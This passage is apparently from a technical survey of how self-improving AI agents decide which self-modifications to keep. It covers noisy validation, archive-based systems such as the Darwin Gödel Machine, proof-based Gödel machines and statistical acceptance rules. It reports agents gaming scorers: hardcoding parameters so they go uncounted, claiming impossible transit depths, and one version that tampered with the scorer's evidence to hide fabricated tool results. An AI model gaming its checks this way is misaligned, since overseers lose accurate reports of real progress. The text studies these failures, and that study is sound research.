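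Most systems reuse the same validation tasks in every round, so when a prompt wins by luck, later candidates have to beat its lucky score. Fewer useless candidates may then get through, but the recorded score keeps rising. Suppose 30 prompts, each of which solves 60% of tasks in the long run, are run on the same 40 tasks, and their scores vary independently. The best prompt will typically solve about 30 of the 40 tasks. The greedy rule ends up keeping that prompt, and the developer sees a rise from 60% to 75% although nothing has improved. A prompt that really solves 65% of tasks would average 26 out of 40, so it would usually lose to the lucky one.

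Running the incumbent again in each round removes some of this luck if its answers vary from run to run. But a prompt that happens to suit those 40 tasks still has an advantage, and the proposer will build its next changes on that prompt. ZayxShawn compares the process to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever reaches significance. Fresh tasks in each round would solve the problem, but they are rarely available.

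### When the scorer is wrong

These calculations assume that the scorer marks each task correctly. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually full record of what happens when it doesn't. In October 2026, the system described in the paper worked on 14 problems, ranging from quantum circuits to the search for planets in telescope data. In each run, an agent tried to improve on an earlier solution, and a program scored the result. Of 104 runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but eight of those owed all or part of their gain to a faulty scorer that Ganesan later fixed. The runs produced solutions to research problems, not changes to the agent, but a self-improving agent could likewise keep a change because of a scoring error.

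One task was to build the smallest transformer, the type of network behind language models, that could add two ten-digit numbers. The agents had reached five parameters. In the next session, an agent lowered the count to one within two and a half minutes by writing four of the parameters into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In the planet search, agents claimed dips in starlight of 500% to 1,200%, which is impossible because a planet can block at most 100% of a star's light. After Ganesan tightened that scorer, another agent noticed that the scorer still didn't limit events seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

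Collecting more data doesn't fix this kind of error, because the scorer makes the same mistake each time. Ganesan also kept a private score that the agents never saw, an idea from the research system AIDE². This can expose a solution that fits only the public data. But where a program could check a solution exactly, the same program produced both scores, so a flaw in it affected both.

A faulty scorer can also hide real improvements. In one run, an agent set itself the task of designing a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The record was 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Under the greedy rule, the system would have rejected the new record. An automatic test on known cases, an audit by a second agent and an independent check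 of the final answer all missed the mistake. It did no damage, because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons.

On a chip-design task, the score reached its maximum once a design used half the original energy. The first two agents both passed that point, so later improvements could not raise the score. After Ganesan extended the score's range, agents again cut the energy by more than half.

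Testing the scorer on cases with known answers helped. The final scorer for the planet search accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates in one set and 30 of 49 known planets in another, and rejected all 80 random fakes. Reading the agents' notes also helped. In two of the four cases where agents exploited a scorer, they had described the loophole in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

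The Infinity Machine uses a different rule for changes to the agent's own prompts, tools and skills. The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two groups of tasks, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times the incumbent's. The system holds any change that raises the score by more than 0.3 for a person to review. This rule is looser than the greedy one in one respect, since it could accept a series of small losses.

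Only one candidate reached this check, a set of four lessons the system had drawn from earlier runs. One group's score rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the other's stayed at 1.000, the maximum. The greedy rule would have accepted the lessons because the first group's score rose. But the system rejected them because they doubled the cost of running the agent. Ganesan judged the gain to be within the noise of a single run.

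## Keeping many versions and judging them by their descendants

As the GEPA comparison suggested, the greedy rule can discard a version that would have been a better starting point for later edits. Suppose an agent replaces its clumsy file-editing tool with a more precise one. It uses the new tool badly at first and solves fewer tasks, so the greedy rule rejects the change. One more edit explaining how to use the tool might have taken the agent past its old score.

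To avoid this, some researchers keep many versions of the agent in an archive. The system makes each new version by modifying a copy of an archived one, called its parent. A version's descendants are all the versions later derived from it. A weak version that leads to a strong one is called a stepping stone.

When a system keeps only one version, a single acceptance rule decides which version it stores, which it edits next and which people use. An archive lets the system make these decisions separately. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HADA, which rewrites the code of optimisation algorithms. HADA archives every version, including those that crash. It never picks a crashed version as the parent of a new one. Among the rest, it favours versions with high scores and few children, so it can edit a version that doesn't have the best score.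 When the search ends, it returns the version with the best score, which the researchers then train for longer and test with more runs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system with an archive is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that edits its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, are a different team from those behind ACE and Self-Harness. They borrowed half the name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its proofs with test results. The first agent in the archive was deliberately simple: the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

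1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Diagnose a weakness. A separate model, o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement, such as a better search tool.
3. Edit. The parent carries out this proposal on its own code, just as it would work on anyone else's software. The result is a new version, the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. On one benchmark, the strongest versions get a further 140.
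5. Admit the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

The last step sets no minimum score and keeps every version that can still edit code. A version that can't edit code can't produce children, so there is no reason to keep it, but any other version might lead to a better one. Even this rule excluded many versions, since only 51% of those DGM created in the main experiment could still edit code.

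A low score instead reduces a version's chance of becoming a parent. DGM gives each version the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The chance of selection is the version's weight divided by the total for the archive. Take a version that solves half its tasks and already has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. A version that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so DGM is slightly more likely to try the weaker one. No version's chance ever falls to zero unless it solves every task, when there is nothing left to improve.

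### What DGM achieved in 2025

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. One of the most productive changes in the SWE-bench run gave version 24 a new editing command, which replaces an exact piece of text and fails if that text is missing or appears more than once. Many later versions descended from version 24. Other changes had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

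On the path from the first agent to the best one, two agents scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. The greedy rule would have rejected both changes. With only 60 tasks, though, a small drop might be bad luck. The archive helps in that case too, because a promising line can continue after an unlucky test.

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM with parts of it removed or altered:

| Set-up | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
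|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the version with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The bottom row isn't a fair test of the greedy rule because, without an archive, this set-up kept each new working version whatever its score, so a bad edit became the starting point for the next one. The second row is closer to the greedy rule, and it trails full DGM by about 10 points on one benchmark and 8 on the other. Three DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the Polyglot gap is larger than DGM's variation between runs.

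The set-ups ran for the same number of rounds, but full DGM cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the set-ups in the bottom two rows cost about $10,000 each. Better agents often cost more to run, which may explain part of the extra cost, but the comparison doesn't show what the cheaper set-ups would have achieved with another $12,000.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to correct a fault in the agent. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out the results of tool calls it had never made, such as a report that all tests had passed. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. One version reached 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it did so by changing the evidence that the scoring program relied on, and the fault remained.

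The archive records each version's parent and the code that changed, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to a single edit. Finding the problem by reading the agent's whole program would have taken longer. But the record is useful only if someone reads it, and a system that automatically returned the highest-scoring version would have returned this one despite the problem. The archive also held a version that scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that scored them.

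### Judging a version by its descendants

DGM favours parents with high scores because editing an agent is a coding task, so a better coder should also be better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. After each search had finished, it compared every version's own score with the highest score that any of its descendants reached. In the DGM runs, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For SICA, another coding agent that edits itself and always starts from its best version, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. A version's own score is therefore a weak guide to how good its descendants will be.

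Wang and colleagues propose judging a parent by its whole family. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, an idea they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define a version's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as how good the best member of its clade can be expected to be when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where a′ ranges over version a and all its descendants, U is the share of tasks a version truly solves, and E averages over the ways the rest of the search might go. Nobody can measure this during a search, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

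estimated CMP = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose version A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40. Version B solves 9 of 20, but its descendants solve 26 of 40.

| | Own tasks | Descendants' tasks | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12/20 (60%) | 10/40 (25%) | 22/60 (37%) |
| Version B | 9/20 (45%) | 26/40 (65%) | 35/60 (58%) |

The greedy rule would build on A. If the two have the same number of children, DGM's formula also favours A, giving it nearly twice B's weight. The pooled results favour B, because edits have tended to improve B and make A worse. Pooling also makes the estimate steadier, because it uses 60 attempts instead of 20.

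HGM chooses which version to edit using Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options under uncertainty. For each version, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the clade's results, then edits the version with the highest draw. A version with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even when another version has a higher pooled rate. With the numbers above, B would get a higher draw than A about 99% of the time. The draws vary less as the budget runs out, so late in the search HGM concentrates on the clades with the best results.

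B can be the better parent without being the best version to deploy. If its only descendants are two children that solved 11 and 15 of their 20 tasks, the second child is the obvious candidate.

CMP depends on the best member of a clade, but the pooled rate estimates it with an average, which can hide one excellent version among several poor ones. HGM reduces this problem by testing strong versions more often, which gives them more weight in the average. Pooling also credits an ancestor with successes that may be due more to later edits, and it can't show which edit produced them.

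The idea of judging a change by what follows it is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which let a program modify itself and undid modifications by backtracking. Wang and colleagues explain that the algorithm removed modifications at each checkpoint if they had not been followed by a higher long-term rate of reward. It followed a single line of changes and did not compare branches.

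### How well the lineage measure worked

In HGM's runs, the pooled estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid using the best descendant's score to predict itself, Wang and colleagues excluded the version's own results and the whole branch containing that descendant. These correlations give more weight to versions with more test results. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.87. The correlation may also be inflated because a version with many descendants has more chances of producing a high score, and HGM creates more descendants in the families it already rates highly.

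HGM also allocates tests differently. DGM tests each new version on a fixed block of tasks, so a version that fails the first nine still runs the tenth. HGM runs one task at a time, then decides whether to test an existing version again or create a new one. It creates a version whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests, it has about 55 versions, each tested roughly 15 times on average.

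All three systems started from the same agent and had a limit of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 SWE-bench tasks to DGM's 32, a difference that chance could easily produce, and its lead on Polyglot is similarly small. Its time saving is much larger, but at least part of that comes from running edits and tests in parallel. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing parents by their descendants.

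In a longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Some of the gain could be luck, because HGM chose the agent using those same tasks. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark, the chosen agent solved 40.1% and the first agent 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than HGM's agent.

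Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with exact knowledge of CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. The result is a reason to estimate CMP, but it doesn't guarantee anything about HGM, which has only the pooled estimate.

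### Letting the improvement procedure change

DGM's agents can edit their own code, but not the step in which o1 reads a failure and proposes what to change. People wrote that step with coding in mind. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as DGM, makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both agents. The first meta agent was told only to modify any part of the code. The system keeps DGM's archive and uses a very similar rule for choosing parents.

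The researchers ran this system on two tasks at once. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and write reward functions, the scoring formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the typical run predicted 71% of decisions correctly on test papers. The first agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required form. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without an archive, the typical run stayed at zero on papers and reached 0.116 on the robot task. In these runs too, each new version replaced the last regardless of its score, so the result is weak evidence of how well a single incumbent with a good acceptance rule would do.

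Some of the edits improved how the system learned from its own history. One meta agent built a memory file that later versions could read. An entry in that file recorded that an earlier edit had made the paper reviewer far too lenient. The reviewer was accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen from 61% two versions earlier to 52%. The next edit set explicit grounds for rejection.

Hyperagents also tested whether some versions were valuable for the descendants they could produce. From each earlier run, the researchers picked the version whose descendants had improved most on it. They gave less weight to gains that took many edits to appear, since those depend less on the starting version. They then gave the chosen versions a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and every one scored zero. After 50 rounds in which a chosen version's meta agent made all the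 edits, the best resulting agent typically scored 0.63. When the original meta agent made the edits, the best agent typically still scored zero. Transferring only the chosen meta agent, without its task agent, gave 0.62.

The advantage shrank in longer runs where the meta agents could also edit themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that began with the chosen versions reached 0.64 and runs that began with the original agent reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting from a better parent saved time here, but there is no clear sign that it led to a better final agent.

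A further experiment tested how much the choice of parent matters. The average score across the paper and robot tasks rose from 0.030 to 0.428 when the system picked parents at random, and to 0.532 when it used the researchers' rule. When the agents started with random choice but could rewrite the rule themselves, the score reached 0.491. With five runs of each method, the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on skill in choosing parents, though part of it again came from agents simply learning to answer in the right format.

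### Cost, and choosing one version to deploy

The main expense of keeping hundreds of versions is testing them, not storing them. A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and testing a single version on 60 tasks cost around $350. A developer with a small budget might do better to keep only the current best version and spend the money on more validation tasks.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an expensive search that keeps improving is better than a cheap one that stalls, and that prices are falling. The cost depends heavily on the model and the tasks. For example, 60 Polyglot tasks with the smaller model o3-mini cost about $5. Wang and colleagues spent roughly $5,000 on their experiments with all three systems, using cheaper models than DGM's original run. But more spending may not keep bringing gains, since improvement in Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

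Luck is a greater problem at the end of the search. Inaccurate scores are tolerable during the search because a version that got lucky is only one possible parent among many. But people usually need one version to use, and the highest score in a large archive is probably partly due to luck. DGM's best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The full benchmark wasn't noticeably harder for the first agent, which scored 14.0% on the search tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark. The best agent's gain over the first was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the search tasks.

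The remedy is to require stronger evidence for deploying a version than for keeping it. During its search, HADA tests each version with five runs after a short training period, then tests the final version with ten runs after training it four times as long. More runs give a better estimate of the chosen version's performance, but they can't show whether the search passed over a better one.

HGM takes account of how many tests each version has had by comparing cautious estimates of their success rates, each taken from the low end of the range that fits the version's results. For example, a version that solved 9 of 10 tasks has a raw success rate of 90%, but the 1st percentile of its range is about 53%. A version that solved 45 of 60 has a raw rate of 75%, but its 1st percentile is about 60%, so HGM would return the second version. This caution matters because easy tasks finish sooner when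 tests run in parallel, which makes new versions look better than they are. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks before their success rates fell quickly, an effect that had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

A cautious estimate guards against short lucky streaks, but not against a version that happens to suit the tasks used in the search, so the developer still needs a test set.

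## Requiring proof, or a limit on what changes can reach

A high score may be partly luck, however many tasks a developer runs. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, because its conclusion is true whenever its assumptions are. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine therefore changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. Nobody has built a complete one, and later systems that share its name rely on weaker evidence. Statistical Gödel Machines, for example, use statistical tests.

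### How the Gödel machine decides

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including itself.

A utility function defines what the machine is trying to maximise. A typical choice is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

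u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E averages over the ways its environment might respond. The designer also supplies axioms, the statements from which every proof starts. They cover how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what is known about the environment, the rules of probability, the utility function and the full text of the initial program. The machine then works as follows:

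1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove that u is higher if the machine switches to it now than if the machine keeps its present program and goes on searching.
2. It builds the proof only from axioms and fixed rules of inference, so no invalid step can enter.
3. Once it has a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software.

The proof only has to establish which option is better, not the exact utility of either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If installing the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that doing so is worthwhile. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one.

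### What "optimal" means here

Unlike the greedy rule, which compares a candidate only with the current version, the Gödel machine also takes into account what the current version might later find, because it would keep searching if left unchanged. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the machine's axioms don't contradict one another, any rewrite it runs has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another.

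The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that it will end up as the best possible program. For example, if the machine has found a modest improvement and a much better one would take ten more years of searching, adopting the modest one now can be the optimal choice.

### Why no practical agent meets the conditions

The first difficulty is writing the axioms. To prove that the new prompt that solved 26 of 40 tasks is better than the old one, an agent would have to derive how a model with billions of weights will answer future requests under each prompt, and nobody has axioms that make this possible. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probabilities, so the machine can reason about an uncertain world. But someone still has to choose the right probabilities. Axioms can be consistent but false, and the machine could correctly derive from a false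 axiom that a harmful change is good.

Finding the proof can also take far too long. The initial proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in the sense that the slowdown doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem, but the slowdown can still be enormous. Language models now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems and could be much better proof searchers, but they don't solve the problem of finding true axioms.

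A third obstacle would remain even with true axioms and unlimited time. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a machine that wants to approve a successor with the same proof system. The successor will act on whatever that system proves, so to show that its actions will be good, the machine has to prove that everything the system proves is true. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. The argument fails even for a successor almost identical to the machine. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

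One way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker proof system, but a machine that starts seven levels above the weakest system can then justify only seven rewrites. Adding an axiom that successors are trustworthy leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it later, so waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising approach that allows endless rewrites for a restricted class of goals, but they regard the general problem as open.

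Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that a Gödel machine could find such a proof.

There has been at least one attempt to build the machine. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described software that could pause and inspect itself about 50 million times a second on a desktop computer. He was still working on a formal description of how the system ran, and named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He doubted that anyone could program such a machine, start it and simply wait. He expected AI systems to need tests and corrections as they grew, much as schoolchildren do.

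### What agents can prove today

Proof is practical for narrower claims, such as the claim that an agent will never break a given rule. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes agent programs that must obey fixed rules on every valid input. Whenever such a program calls a model, a checker compares the output with a formal requirement. If the output fails, the program calls the model again, and after repeated failures it uses fallback code that a verifier has already proved correct. The guarantee still holds after further training of the model because it doesn't depend on the model's weights.

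SEVerA separately measures how well the agent does its job, using examples. On an airline customer service benchmark, its agent never broke the formal rules but completed only 52.6% of the tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code for proving theorems. The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These checks give the agent an exact score on past problems, but they don't prove that a rewrite will help on future ones.

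### A proved gain that harms learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that also requires proof, but has less to prove. It makes a change if it can prove that its utility will rise immediately, judged on the limited evidence it has. They show that such an agent can lose its ability to learn.

The danger comes from capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit. A predictor turns an input into an answer, and a family is the set of predictors the agent can choose from. A high-capacity family can fit almost any examples, including random ones, so a good fit is weak evidence that the chosen predictor will do well on new inputs. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

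In the paper's example, the input is a number x between −1 and 1 and the answer is plus or minus. The agent answers with the sign of a polynomial of degree d, whose graph can cross zero at most d times. A straight line can cross only once, so it can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points plus, minus, plus. In general, the VC dimension is d + 1.

Suppose the correct label is plus whenever x is above zero. The agent has ten evenly spaced examples, from −0.9 to 0.9, and the two outermost are mislabeled. It raises the degree by one whenever this lets it fit more examples.

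| Degree | VC dimension | Examples fitted | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 of 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

The values in the last column hold if new inputs fall evenly across the range and the graph crosses zero midway between examples. The agent can easily prove that both increases in degree pass its test, because it only has to count. But the proof covers only the fit to the ten examples, and accuracy on new inputs falls.

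Here the growth stops at degree 3 because that degree already fits all ten examples. It never has to stop if the agent's utility also rewards capacity for its own sake. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn, assuming such a reward and an endless supply of changes that add capacity without worsening the fit. Their proof doesn't cover an agent that values only a better fit. It also doesn't show a flaw in Schmidhuber's rule. That rule counts reward over the machine's whole life, so it would include the later mistakes if the axioms described them correctly.

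Their main theorem needs no such reward. Let G be the set of all predictors the agent could reach through any series of changes that its rule allows. Then the agent has a general guarantee of learning if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

A general guarantee means that, for any tolerance and any confidence level below 100%, some fixed number of examples is enough to get within that tolerance of the best predictor in G with that confidence, whatever the data look like. If K is finite, then as the agent sees more examples, the observed error rates approach the true ones for every predictor in G at once. If K is infinite, then however many examples the agent has seen, G can label some larger set in every possible way, so the labels seen from that set don't narrow down the rest.

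The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, which isn't true for an agent whose users bring new kinds of work each month. It also assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that only one part of the agent changes at a time unless G covers all the parts together. It concerns the number of examples, not computing time.

Capping the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A single fixed program has a VC dimension of zero because it is a family of one, but the VC dimension of the set of all programs is unlimited. An agent that rewrites its code could pass the check on every version and still have an unlimited G.

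### The Two-Gate rule

To keep G within bounds, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. For polynomials, this is just a maximum degree. It must also satisfy

validation error(candidate) ≤ validation error(incumbent) − (2ε + τ).

Here ε is the largest gap to expect between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is the smallest true gain the designer wants.

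Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. The candidate must then cut the validation error by 5 points, say from 30% to 25%. The incumbent's true error is at least 28% and the candidate's at most 27%, so the true error falls by at least one point. With high probability, every change the rule accepts lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes can pass. If the agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best predictor in the family has 10%, it can accept at most 20 changes.

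Unlike the greedy rule, Two-Gate can safely use the same validation tasks in every round, because ε already accounts for every predictor in the family, including those that score well by chance. This holds as long as the designer fixes the family and the thresholds before seeing the validation results.

The price is a large validation set. Roughly,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation tasks and δ is the chance that the validation bound fails. The exact formula has a constant in front, taken here as 1. With K = 4, as for polynomials of degree 3, and δ = 5%, getting ε down to 2 points takes about 17,500 tasks. With 40 tasks ε is about 42 points, so a candidate would need a gain of more than 80 points. A rise from 24 to 26 correct answers is nowhere near enough.

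The guarantee also fails if the agent can edit the rule, since an agent seeking more capacity has a reason to loosen the cap. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any edit to it to preserve the cap. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect these safeguards themselves.

### Why no automatic rule is always right

Both designs allow some good changes to be rejected. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic rule can accept every good change and reject every bad one. The rule has to give an answer in finite time, but a program's quality may depend on what it does over an unlimited run.

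Suppose the goal is to output 1, and the incumbent outputs 0. The proposer writes a candidate that runs the acceptance rule on its own code, then outputs 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it. The rule therefore either accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or rejects a true improvement. Such a candidate exists for every automatic rule, because a program can refer to its own code.

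Hiding the rule makes such a candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. Letting the rule toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely answer. A second theorem covers an easier job, in which a search program has to return just one improvement whenever the proposer's list contains one. No search program that always stops can do this for every proposer, even if it can read the proposer's code.

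A rule can easily avoid false acceptances by rejecting every change. Requiring proof also avoids them if the proof system is sound, and it can still let some improvements through. But Moser and colleagues show that any such requirement misses infinitely many true improvements, because a computer can list every provable improvement but not every true one. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine that requires proof must ignore improvements it can't prove, and replies that people can't do much with them either. That reply is too strong, because people often adopt unproven changes after testing them, and many of those changes work.

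Both guarantees hold again if every run has a time limit and the proposer offers a limited number of candidates, because the rule can then run every candidate and compare the results. But the guarantees apply to the time-limited score, which may differ from true performance.

### A rising score with falling performance

Proposition 2 of the same paper shows how far the two can diverge. An agent might face six tasks, each with a one-minute limit. Its first version solves all six but needs two minutes for each, so it scores zero. Each later version solves one more task instantly and gives a wrong answer on another, while the rest still take two minutes.

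| Version | Solved instantly | Solved in two minutes | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rule that compares the time-limited scores accepts every change, while the true score falls from six to three. In the same pattern with any even number of tasks, 2k, the measured score rises from 0 to k as the true score falls from 2k to k. The result doesn't depend on luck or cheating. A capacity cap wouldn't help, since these versions could all belong to one small family and the validation error would still come from the time-limited score.

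Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally rerunning versions with a longer one. With a three-minute limit, the first version would score six and the second five, which would expose the loss. This works only if the longer limit gives the slow answers time to finish. An open question is how quickly the loss could grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

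### How much this matters for language-model agents

Worst-case theorems may reveal little about ordinary agents, since a model that edits a prompt doesn't usually write a program that runs the acceptance rule and then does the opposite. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems rule out only a guarantee covering every possible candidate, which leaves room for self-improvement and for useful acceptance rules in limited settings. But they add that a proposer can learn to predict the rule from past acceptances and rejections, and can then write changes that pass the rule without improving the agent. That is a reasonable concern, though experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

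The drift result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on an unusual candidate. Many benchmarks have time limits, and an agent can easily gain speed by skipping checks. But the example shows only that such a decline is possible, not that it is common.

The capacity theorem faces a similar objection, since modern neural networks often work far better than worst-case bounds predict. Wang and colleagues answer that a fixed network with high capacity may work well, but an agent that can keep adding capacity eventually loses any general guarantee. They are right, but an agent can lose that guarantee without getting worse. ACE, for example, improved while its playbook grew.

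For many language-model agents, capacity is finite but too large for the theorem to be useful in practice. For example, an agent might use a fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and change only the prompt, choosing any 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, so the VC dimension is at most about 16,600. The general guarantee holds, but by the rough formula above, the agent would need more than six million validation tasks to bring ε down to 5 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems need better estimates of capacity, ones that remain valid when an agent changes several of its parts.

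## Requiring statistical evidence

Wang, Dorchen and Jin's Two-Gate rule needs a very large validation set because its margin has to cover every version the agent could reach. An agent actually tests perhaps a few hundred candidates in a long run, and most statistical rules focus on those. They accept a candidate only if its results would be unlikely to arise by luck alone. The developer chooses the allowed chance of error, often 5%.

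Statistical evidence is weaker than a proof, since some errors will get through. But it requires assumptions about how the developer chose the validation tasks and what the proposer knows about them, rather than axioms about how a language model will respond to a prompt. The rules differ mainly in these assumptions and in whether the limit on errors applies to a single decision or to a whole run.

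### Three causes of false acceptance

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three ways in which a useless change can pass.

Selection within a round favours the luckiest of several candidates. If each of eight useless prompts independently has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 34%.

Repeated testing has the same effect over time. If an agent tests one useless prompt per round with the same 5% test, it has a 79% chance of accepting at least one of them in 30 rounds.

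The remaining cause is adaptation to the validation tasks. Suppose one of the 40 tasks needs a date in an unusual format, and the proposer is told that the last candidate failed it. The proposer may then add an instruction about dates to the next prompt that fixes this task and helps with nothing else. A statistical test doesn't account for this gain, because it came from feedback on the task rather than from chance.

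Standard corrections divide the permitted error among all the tests. This accounts for selection and repetition but not for adaptation, because the corrections assume that nobody chose the candidates by looking at the tasks. Using new tasks in every round would remove adaptation, but not selection or repetition.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* recommends reducing the effect of selection with cautious estimates like those HGM uses to choose its final version. The paper distinguishes this effect from errors that affect every candidate, which show up only on tasks not used for selection.

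### Counting only the tasks that differ

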